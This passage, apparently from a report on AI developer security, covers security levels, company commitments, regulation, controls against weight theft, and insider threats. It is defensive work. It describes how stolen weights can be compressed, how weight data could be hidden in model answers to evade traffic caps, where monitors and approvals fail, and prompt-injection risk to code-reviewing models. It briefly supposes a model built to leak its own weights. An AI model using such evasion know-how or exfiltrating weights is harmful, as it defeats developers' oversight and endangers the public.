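Model weights are easier to guard than a good idea because they are bulky and kept in a fixed location. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer design behind modern language models. Experts they consulted said an insight that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

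Know-how is held in code, documents and conversations, which each need different protection. Many employees need it to do their jobs, and they will still remember it after they leave and the company cancels their logins.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's levels to this problem with the help of 20 experts at a May 2025 workshop. Most of the 44 attack vectors on their list come from the earlier work, but six are new, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and the risk from former employees. The experts worried most about human sources. They judged that even amateurs could use some methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

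The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five classes of attacker and add to the controls for weights. Their central idea is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At ISL2, staff informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, labelled documents, a ban on personal devices for AI research, and software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

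Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to noticeably interfere with work. Their experts mostly agreed on the need for strong measures and on the burden these would impose, but disagreed over whether the protection justified the burden. The answer depends partly on how long a secret will last, because some methods give a company only a few weeks' lead before a rival discovers them independently. A developer may reasonably choose a lower level for its know-how than for its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

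### What developers promise

Some developers publish the protection they aim for, as Anthropic does in its ASL-3 Security Standard. As mentioned earlier, the standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of their skill. The only employees the standard covers are therefore those who can't reach these systems. Anthropic said it would keep strengthening these protections, but on this point ASL-3 requires less than RAND's SL3.

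The 2025 policy was more specific about the effort required. It called for independent tests by well-known red-teamers, and Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. In October 2024, the company had also published non-binding descriptions of 17 groups of planned security controls, from software updates to fake model weights used as bait.

In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, changed the nature of this commitment by separating what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections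 would set the pace. It also stopped listing required controls for future models, having found such lists "overly rigid".

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but doesn't guarantee that they will work against attackers who adapt. Goals with target dates are now in a separate roadmap. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and in October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres. On 30 November the company announced a delay in training its next model, partly to improve security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues.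 That figure is evidence of effort, but outsiders can't determine from it how many issues remain.

Other developers word their commitments differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security of about SL2 on RAND's scale, which does not cover insiders, for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 or higher for models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of safeguard for highly capable models, including access management, layered defences and audits, but does not assign a RAND level. In August 2025, xAI said that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026. Because these policies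 change quickly, anyone relying on one should check its date.

Critics doubt that such promises can be checked. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* reads the 2025 standard literally. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, which the essay takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Cloud companies own machines that Anthropic's models run on, so Anthropic would have to withstand a spy with physical access to those machines. The essay argues about what such a spy could do and doesn't show that anyone has tried, but it does show how broad a commitment to protect against "corporate espionage" can be.

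The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as good. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about the training delay, since Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original and new dates. Tech Trenches still believes some delay occurred, because Anthropic's share prospectus also disclosed one, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

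Companies have a fair reason to keep the details of their security secret, because attackers could use them. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting its roadmap, which all full-time employees can read in full. But outsiders get little information. The section on weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report takes up about two pages of more than a hundred. The February policy also provides for a yearly outside review, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. An independent test of the defences, with the overall result published and the details kept private, would answer the critics better than a longer policy.

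### What the rules require

Laws more often require developers to have a security plan than to meet a specific security level. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside non-state attackers. The code lists security measures, but developers can substitute others that achieve the same objective. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models were due to begin in August 2026.

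California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main publication duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law makes a published promise harder to ignore, but it does not say how strong the security must be, so a developer can comply by promising little and keeping that promise.

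NIST's overlays adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but private developers normally don't unless a contract requires it. The overlays save a small company the work of figuring out which of several hundred controls apply.

### Fixed levels or flexible frameworks

RAND and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on fixed lists. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved from set levels towards letting each organisation define its own needs. That suits a company that would bear the whole loss itself. But two companies can follow the same framework and reach very different ideas of what is secure enough, which RAND sees as a problem when a theft could also hurt the public. Its levels give companies a common standard for judging their security.

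Anthropic's complaint about rigidity is also reasonable. A list written in 2024 may require a control that new technology has made pointless, or omit one that has become essential. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that too prescriptive a framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs. The levels also become outdated as attackers improve.

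The choice between a flexible framework and a fixed list depends on who checks the result. A flexible framework can work well if a competent outsider judges the developer's argument. If the developer judges itself, it can easily drop whatever is expensive. A fixed list is cruder, but an employee, a customer or a board member can go through it and ask why something is missing. A small developer with no outside judge should treat a fixed level as its minimum and allow exceptions as the EU code does, in writing and with a substitute that achieves the same objective.

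### Levels for the example developer

The example developer plans for attackers up to OC3 and would lose $1 billion if somebody stole its weights. RAND designed its security levels around weight theft, so for the other assets a level is shorthand for the class of attacker the defences should stop.

| Asset | Main harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft | SL3 |
| Credentials and code that can reach the weights | Theft of credentials, alteration of code | SL3 |
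| Other credentials and code | Theft | SL2 |
| Training data | Alteration | SL3 for changing it, SL2 for reading it |
| Know-how | Theft | ISL2, with ISL3 for a few lasting secrets |
| Customer data | Theft | SL2, with early deletion |
| Data centres | Disruption | SL3 where the weights are, plus spare capacity at the other site |
| Staff | Injury and threats | No RAND level applies; a separate safety plan |

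The weights need SL3 because criminal syndicates, competitors and insiders are all in OC3 and have reason to want them. SL2 would not protect against the 300 people who already have a badge. SL4 is meant to defend against states, which the board has decided not to plan for, so the developer can also ignore current work on an SL5 standard.

SL3 then also applies to any password that unlocks the billion-dollar weights file and any program that reads it. The developer can keep this affordable by reducing the number of such passwords and programs. For training data, the stricter level applies to the few people and systems allowed to change the collection, because an insider could do lasting damage by altering it, while a thief would mostly get public web pages.

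The security level for know-how is the hardest to choose. The threat profile includes competitors at OC3, which points to ISL3, but applying ISL3 to all research would slow everyone down, and speed may be the company's main advantage. So the developer uses ISL3 only for methods that it expects to stay valuable for a year or more and that a rival couldn't easily work out. It accepts that a determined competitor may learn the rest, and a named manager signs off on that risk.

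The developer protects customer data at SL2 because it can limit the loss more cheaply by keeping less of it. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, a gang that breaks in can steal only a month's worth. SL2 doesn't stop a curious employee from reading customers' conversations, so the developer adds one SL3 measure and requires a second person's approval before anyone opens them.

Both data centres belong to landlords, and under SL3 suppliers should be about as secure as the developer. The leases must therefore allow inspections, sweeps for hidden devices and red-team tests. A landlord that refuses can still host the public website, but not the weights. Spare capacity matters because no level of protection against theft will keep the service running if protesters close a site for a day.

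The developer has 300 employees and would need 15 to 30 security staff at the rate Anthropic expected for ASL-3, which is too many to hire at once. It should first bring the whole company up to SL2, since SL3 includes every SL2 control and an unpatched laptop could otherwise let an intruder bypass the new defences.

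## Keeping the model weights from being copied

The example developer has chosen SL3 for its weights, so it has to stop criminal syndicates and its own employees from copying a 1-terabyte file. The controls below are listed in the order a developer would install them. The order matters because a strict limit on the traffic leaving one server doesn't protect a second copy on a forgotten server.

### Stray copies

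Copies of a model accumulate during ordinary work. Training software periodically saves the weights in case a machine fails, researchers copy them to a spare server for an experiment, and backup programs duplicate these copies. At SL2, RAND asks a developer either to block copying outside approved places or to search its network regularly for copies.

Deleting unneeded copies of the weights keeps an opportunist or a syndicate that breaks into a neglected test server from finding them there. Researchers lose some convenience, since they can't keep last month's model at hand just in case. A search for exact duplicates alone will miss versions that a researcher has stored at lower numerical precision or trained a little further, which may be worth almost as much to a thief.

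A developer can't search other organisations' machines, and the two leaks that RAND cites seem to have started on such machines. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on a public message board. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. No break-in has been reported in either case. Better defences against intruders at Meta or Mistral would not have helped, because the files probably leaked from a person or organisation that was allowed to have them.

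The safest course is therefore to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let customers use the model there. A developer that has to hand out the weights can at least mark each recipient's copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared several defences in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and favoured forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that identify a copy, because they took few resources to add and were reasonably hard to remove. A watermark can show whose copy leaked, which may deter a customer who has a contract and a reputation to lose, but it can't undo the leak.

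### Central storage and encryption

Once the stray copies are gone, the developer needs to prevent new ones. At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers can't make copies themselves. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, have to approve each new copy. The developer uses the machines that hold the weights for nothing else and, unlike many cloud customers, doesn't share those machines with other companies.

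Storing the weights centrally, using dedicated machines, and requiring approval for experiments stops a thief who has stolen an ordinary employee's login and an insider who wants to secretly keep a copy. Dedicated machines cost more to rent, and approval may delay an experiment by a day. Central storage also concentrates the risk, because an attacker who takes over the software that manages the store may reach every copy at once. That software therefore needs the same protection as the weights.

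Encrypted weights can be read only by someone with the key. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption from SL2 upward, with the keys kept in a separate key management system. A burglar who steals a disk from a rented data centre then can't read the weights on it, and neither can one of the landlord's technicians who finds an old backup. Researchers hardly notice the encryption, because the machines encrypt and decrypt the file automatically.

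Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't protect them while the model is running, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to run it. An attacker who controls a machine serving the public can read the weights from its memory. An attacker who steals the key can also decrypt a stored copy, so the key should never be on the same machine as a backup of the weights.

### Fewer people with access

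RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Everyone has to renew their access periodically.

These ceilings suit a company larger than the example developer, where 100 people would be a third of the staff. The earlier invented figure, a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that any one person helps an attacker, can be used to estimate how much a smaller group would reduce the risk.

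| People who can reach the weights | Chance that at least one helps an attacker in a year |
|---|---|
| 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 20 | 2% |

The true rates are unknown, but at rates this low, halving the number of people with access roughly halves the risk. It also halves the number of logins worth stealing, so it helps against syndicates as well as insiders. Vetting is a separate control that reduces the rate for each person who keeps access.

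RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricting access mostly hinders researchers who study how a model works inside, since they need to read the weights themselves and not just the model's answers.

Access lists can also be incomplete. A company may list 20 people and overlook an administrator who can grant access to others, or an automated program that holds a working key. AI agents that can read the weights belong on the list too.

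### A narrow software interface

Most people who use a model only need to send it text and get text back, or train it further on new examples, and they can do both without reading its weights. The developer can therefore make them go through a program that allows only those actions. Experts who disagreed about how many people should have access had less to disagree about once such an interface was in place, since a person who can use the weights but can't copy them is a smaller risk.

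RAND describes three ways to build one, and a developer can use different ones for different jobs.

The strictest interface offers only functions that the security team has checked. The public can only send and receive text. Trusted researchers can also use functions for training the model, which pass numbers in and out of it without revealing the weights. Checking functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight could be run repeatedly until it had returned them all.

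Another design lets researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests a limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or a third of 1% of the example developer's weights. RAND also suggests a much looser limit of 1 gigabyte a month per person, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who needed only a tenth of the file, about 100 gigabytes, would take more than eight years to copy it with one account, but two months with all 50. The example developer, which has 300 staff, should give out about five such accounts, so that copying the same amount would take 20 months even with all of them.

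For work that needs complete freedom, researchers can use an isolated room. The computers there have no network connection and no working USB ports, and guards check that nobody carries storage devices in or out. The room is expensive, and researchers have to travel to it. Its security also depends on the guards finding every device, which gets harder as devices get smaller.

All three designs stop a curious or angry employee, or a criminal using that employee's laptop. They also hinder researchers more than any other control in this section. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so a developer has to rebuild those tools or confine them to the isolated room. The designs usually fail through exceptions, such as when a team with a deadline gets a temporary way around the interface that is still open a year later.

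### Two people for sensitive actions

Some actions, such as copying the weights to a new data centre or changing the interface's code, remain dangerous even behind a good interface. The developer can require a second person's approval for these actions, as banks do for large transfers.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get somebody else's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. With these controls, one stolen login or one disgruntled engineer is no longer enough to copy the weights.

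Requiring a second party's approval causes delays, especially at night or during holidays. Reviewing code changes takes the most time, and Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help with routine ones. This saves work, but a model reviewing code is vulnerable to prompt injection, so developers that adopt this practice should keep a human as the second party for anything involving the weights.

Approval fails most easily through habit. An approver who gets ten requests a day from a colleague, all of them fine, stops reading them. Approval also fails if the software has an emergency button that skips the second person, and RAND singles out such bypasses as critical to remove. Two conspirators can defeat it, as can a thief who has taken over two employees' computers. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface takes effect, so that more people can notice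 it. A developer at SL3 could easily do the same for changes that aren't urgent.

### Capping outbound traffic

An intruder who can read the weights on one of the developer's servers still has to get them out. A cap on outbound traffic makes that slow, no matter how the intruder got in.

RAND advises a developer to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file. Brown and colleagues found, mostly in tests on small models, that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink it by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time needed to steal it from months to days. The table therefore gives two theft times for the example developer, one for its full terabyte (8 trillion bits) and one for a tenth of it.

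| Outbound speed | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a server, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone read the first alert. Limiting the speed to 1 megabit per second would give the security team at least a week to notice, even if the thief took only the smaller file.

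*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) explains why the speed of a leak matters. A leak that takes hours finishes before people can react. One that takes days or weeks gives them a chance to stop it, and one that takes a year or more may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. A cap on the leak rate is useful if it makes the theft take weeks or years instead of hours.

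The cap must also leave room for the answers sent to customers. Suppose 10,000 people are using the model at once, and each receives 50 tokens (usually short words or parts of words) a second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2 million bytes a second, or 16 megabits. A cap of 1 megabit a second would cut off most of these customers. With a 16-megabit cap, a thief who could use the whole connection would have the full terabyte in 5.8 days and the smaller file in 14 hours. Ten times as many customers would need ten times the speed, which would let a thief copy the same model in a tenth of the time.

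RAND proposes a cap for SL4 that would limit each year's total outbound traffic to about 5% of the size of the weights. For the example developer, that is 50 gigabytes a year, enough to serve about eight people at a time. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for normal service. Both views fit the numbers, but for different kinds of traffic. Researchers' results are small, so a tight cap on them causes little disruption, but a tight cap on the public service is much more disruptive.

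The developer can therefore split the traffic between two connections. The 16-megabit connection carries only text that the model has produced for customers. Everything else, such as researchers' results and system reports, goes through a connection limited to well under 1 megabit per second. A simple filter will detect raw weights sent over the faster connection, and if a thief uses all of its capacity, customers will stop getting answers and complain.

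A patient thief could still hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check in which a separate, trusted computer runs the model again with the same random settings and compares the result with the answer the server sent. Small differences are normal because the hardware isn't perfectly consistent, but an answer that carries hidden data differs more. In their best test, on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief who wanted to stay hidden could use less than 0.5% of the traffic. They calculated that with a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

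If the same rate held for the example developer, the thief could copy only 80 kilobits per second. Copying the smaller file would take almost four months, and the full terabyte more than three years. The check needs extra computers and won't catch a model designed to reveal its own weights. Rinberg and colleagues meant it for developers moving from SL3 to SL4, so the example developer can treat it as a later improvement.

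There are easier ways to save room under a cap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft aimed at the strongest state attackers, suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they leave the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses far better than weights do. If the developer compressed its answers to a quarter of their size before they crossed the boundary, it could lower the cap from 16 megabits to 4. The thief's file would hardly shrink any further, so a full theft would take 23 days instead of six.

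An intruder with an administrator's password can change a limit set in software but can't speed up a slow cable. The example developer should count the traffic from its two data centres together, since a thief who has broken into both can take half the file from each. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

A cap on data transfers hinders researchers mainly when they have to move large files. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending these by courier on encrypted disks, though they admit that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. This drawback matters less to a developer that trains in one place.

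### Logging and watching

Slowing a thief down only helps if someone is watching. From SL2 upward, RAND asks for every sensitive action to be recorded in a log that people can add to but can't edit. At SL3 it also asks for people to check a sample of the activity and for software to flag anything unusual, such as a jump in traffic, very long connections or a lot of output that no human could read. The software has to combine activity across accounts, because a thief with a thousand accounts can keep each one looking normal.

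The developer should also keep a protected master copy of the programs that guard the weights and compare the programs in use with it. A difference may be an honest mistake or an intruder's change, and somebody needs to fix it either way.

Logs work best against insiders, who know that every request is recorded under their name, and against syndicates that need days inside the network. They are less effective against someone who accepts being caught, as some activists do. Logging takes away some of employees' privacy and produces false alarms that take up hours of the security team's time. After enough of these, people stop checking the alerts. Humans are too slow to stop the fastest leaks, so the developer should let the software cut the connection before anyone investigates, even though this will sometimes interrupt a legitimate job.

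### Confidential computing

Disk encryption leaves the weights readable while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that time. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read, and neither can the machine's administrator. The weights arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them only inside this area. Before the decryption key is released, the processor must prove which program it is running, using a built-in digital signature. If someone has altered the program, the key is not released.

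The example developer rents both its data centres, so the main attraction of confidential computing is that it protects the weights from the data centres' owners. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* is based on this concern, that staff at a cloud company could reach a customer's weights. Confidential computing also helps against a criminal who has taken over the server's operating system.

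RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in 2024 they didn't think the version for AI chips was ready for everyday use. RAND places it at SL4 and sets conditions, including that the encryption key never leaves the protected area and that the only program allowed there is checked and signed by the developer and releases nothing except the model's answers. In the 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth.

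The technology still leaves large gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware, so a technician with the right tools and enough time remains a danger. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor as well as the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out. A flaw in the approved program is just as dangerous as before, and so is an insider who can approve a new one. The model's answers still leave the machine in readable form, so the developer needs the traffic cap just as much.

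Confidential computing also slows research, because every change to the program must be checked and signed. That is practical for a public service that changes every few weeks but not for an experiment that changes every hour. The example developer could sensibly use confidential computing for the public service first and leave research in the isolated room.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it announced more than 100 security controls for its ASL-3 standard, including two-person approval for access to weights and a block on unapproved software on staff computers. It considered most of these normal practice at security-conscious companies, except for its limit on outbound bandwidth, which it called "preliminary". It expected to tighten the limit until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to remove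 the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for its models. It did report that setting any limit required its staff to find out what data was leaving and why, which improved their ability to spot attacks. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do, which suggests that the controls had gaps when they began.

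OpenAI has described its measures more briefly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted information about each project to the people working on it, put fingerprint scanners on sensitive labs, blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems, and taken some systems completely offline. In August 2026, a month after a security incident, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was tightening control of access to model weights. It also said it had scaled up the testing of its security controls to suit its next model, Astra.

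All of this evidence comes from the companies or from reporting about them. It shows that leading developers consider these controls practical and that at least one runs a traffic cap alongside a large public service, but not how well any of the controls would work against a determined gang.

### Are weights worth guarding?

The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so some people conclude that guarding weights is a waste of effort. They argue that a criminal who wants a capable, unmonitored model can already get a slightly older one for free, without risking prison, and that the closed model will be ordinary within a year. They think a developer would do better to spend the money on its product. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the hacking abilities of its own.

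The argument is partly right. RAND agrees that securing copies of a model is pointless if the public can already download it. A thief also gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, so the smaller that advantage is, the less reason anyone has to steal.

But a few months' difference can be dangerous when it comes to the most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to restrict the most advanced of these features to a small group of testers. Such restrictions give defenders time to find and repair flaws before criminals have an equally good tool.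 Defenders would lose that time if a syndicate stole the weights in the first week.

A stolen copy would also lack the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons. Open-weight models also run without such server-side safeguards, but their developers know this when they release them and can leave dangerous abilities out. The developer of a closed model may have kept those abilities because it was relying on the filters.

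Theft of the weights is most dangerous before release, when the model's lead over open models is longest and its public safeguards may be unfinished. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Securing only the public service leaves the unreleased weights, the most valuable copy, unprotected.

The case for guarding a model's weights is strong while the model is well ahead of the free ones, particularly if it has dangerous abilities, but it gets weaker every month. For the example developer, the $1 billion loss estimate holds only while customers can't get a nearly equal model for free. The developer should recalculate it whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. When an old model has lost its lead, the developer can move it to SL2 and use the isolated room and the approvers' time for the new one.

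## Guarding against insiders, infiltrators and intruders

Limits on copying the weights reduce the damage each employee could do, but a developer still has to decide whom to hire and whom to let into the building. An insider has legitimate access and misuses it. An infiltrator takes a job, a contract or a visitor's pass to gain access for an attack. An intruder enters without permission, often by walking in behind someone who has it.

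### A route that needs no hacking

Crime syndicates are usually much better at hacking than activists. The gap is smaller at persuading or pressuring people, because anyone can offer money, make a threat or strike up a conversation. Syndicates often bribe employees. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' details and had then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. An activist group with no money can look for a sympathetic employee. Either can use extortion, which may require only an embarrassing secret or a home address.

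Criminals and activists also use some of the same methods. A gang can pose as campaigners to win over a worried researcher, and a researcher who copies a file out of conscience can't control who ends up with it. Both kinds of attacker can send a candidate to a job interview or follow staff through a door. The same controls therefore work against both, even if the developer doesn't know which it is facing.

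On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby by walking closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. The Wall Street Journal, citing records of the incident, reported that he showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed" and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, and a spokesman said Anthropic tells its security team to calm people down and not to detain them. The man may have sincerely wanted to give a warning, but someone who intended harm could have got in the same way and might not have stopped to talk to a guard.

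In the same month, according to police records, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name posted a threat to skin employees' children. He called it punishment for the alleged theft of his work. Police classed the post as a terroristic threat but made no arrest, and the man said he had no desire to hurt anyone. Nobody has reported that Anthropic hired him or that he applied to gain inside access, so this is not a known case of infiltration, but it shows that a recruiter may not know who an applicant really is.

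### Checks before hiring

An identity check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. Vetting then covers their history, such as past employers, qualifications and, where the law allows, criminal records.

Interviews and background checks can both fail against a well-prepared fraud. The security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and the company caught him only when his new laptop began loading malicious software. A state was behind that scheme, but gangs can buy stolen identities too. Meeting candidates and handing over laptops in person makes this kind of fraud harder, but it also slows hiring and puts off some good applicants who live far away.

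Vetting is weakest against people who have not yet done anything wrong. An activist with no criminal record will pass, and so will an engineer who takes a bribe three years later. Asking candidates whether they think AI is dangerous would mainly screen out honest people who are worried about it, because an infiltrator would lie.

### Access that grows with trust

New employees can start with little access and get more as their work requires it and their colleagues come to know them. At the example developer, a new researcher might use the model only through the narrow software interface for the first year. RAND's OC3 operations last several months, so a one-year wait would be longer than most gangs plan for.

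The delay frustrates able recruits, and some will prefer a rival that lets them start at once. Long service is also poor evidence of loyalty. An engineer with ten years' service may have the most access and the deepest grievance, so managers should withdraw access that a job no longer needs, even from senior staff.

### Need-to-know groups

Among publicly known cases, OpenAI went furthest in dividing up its research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company, described a practice called "tenting", which restricted the sharing of code and data, and even conversations, between closed project groups. OpenAI had developed its o1 model this way in 2024. It also vetted staff more strictly, in addition to using the fingerprint scanners and isolated systems mentioned earlier.

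Closed groups limit what one bribed or sympathetic employee can give away. At OpenAI, they also slowed work and made it harder for teams to cooperate. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began giving people access to only the parts they needed.

OpenAI reportedly sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Closed project groups don't prevent that kind of copying, because anyone with an account can collect answers. They also don't stop departing members from taking what they know with them. System administrators and senior managers often belong to every group, which makes them the most valuable targets for bribery.

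Secrecy also creates a safety risk, because fewer colleagues can see a worrying test result and object to it. A developer that divides its research should give at least one reviewer from outside each project the right to see all of that project's work.

### An insider-threat programme

Warning signs are often scattered across a company. The security team may see that an engineer has downloaded an unusual amount of code, while the engineer's manager knows that the engineer was passed over for promotion. An insider-threat programme makes one person responsible for putting such facts together, with help from a lawyer and somebody from human resources, under written rules about when they may do this.

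Colleagues are better than software at noticing many of these signs, such as debts, drinking or fear, but they will speak up only if the usual result is help for the person concerned. Employees facing blackmail need that assurance most, because many will give in if reporting the blackmailer means losing their job. The developer should therefore promise that anyone who promptly reports an approach will not be worse off for it.

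Companies rarely publish their insider cases, and there is little evidence of how well insider-threat programmes work. Software that monitors work accounts misses conversations held elsewhere, and a skilled insider can keep their activity within normal limits. Heavy monitoring may also create the resentment it is meant to detect. The programme's staff can read a great deal about their colleagues and could misuse it. The developer should limit monitoring to work systems, tell employees what is recorded, and let them respond to a finding before any punishment. If a theft seems to be under way, the developer may have to cut someone's access before hearing their response.

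### When people leave

On an employee's last day, the developer should cancel their badge, logins and digital keys within the hour, and shut off any AI agent still running under their name. A laid-off Pinterest designer was able to post a message urging colleagues to "resist" before the company had switched off her accounts, according to The Wall Street Journal. Someone with a key to the model weights could have used that time to copy them.

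Revoking access promptly does nothing about files that a person copied before resigning, so the security team should also review the last few weeks of activity for any departing employee who had sensitive access. Shared passwords also keep working until somebody changes them. A private conversation with a laid-off engineer costs the company nothing, while marching them out past their colleagues may turn disappointment into a grudge.

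### Doors, guards and sweeps

Visitor control requires each visitor to have a named host, show identification, wear a pass that expires that day and stay with an escort. It fails when a bored host lets the visitor leave unescorted. It is also weak against an infiltrator, whose pass and appointment are genuine.

Intruders can follow staff through a door because most people are polite and hold it open. A gate that admits one person per badge doesn't rely on staff to stop them. However, it creates queues in the morning, and intruders can bypass it if the loading bay has an ordinary door.

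Guards can deal with situations that a gate can't, but they may strike or take bribes. In late summer 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home because guards working for its contractor, Allied Universal, might strike, as TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* reported. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, wrote in the American Prospect that the guards at both OpenAI and Anthropic had authorised a strike over stalled pay talks. Their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. One pay dispute could have left two leading developers short of guards in the same week. Attackers may also try to bribe guards, who know the building's routines and can open its doors, and low pay makes a bribe more tempting.

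SL3 requires regular sweeps, in which staff search for hidden microphones, cameras, unfamiliar devices on the network, and people who should not be there. A sweep finds only what is present that day, and a recorder that transmits nothing is hard to detect. Varying the timing helps a little. Sweeps won't help much if employees carry their own phones into the room where they discuss secrets.

### Watching activists

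Guards do better with warning, so developers also collect information about people outside the company. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development, and that the company hoped to predict incidents.

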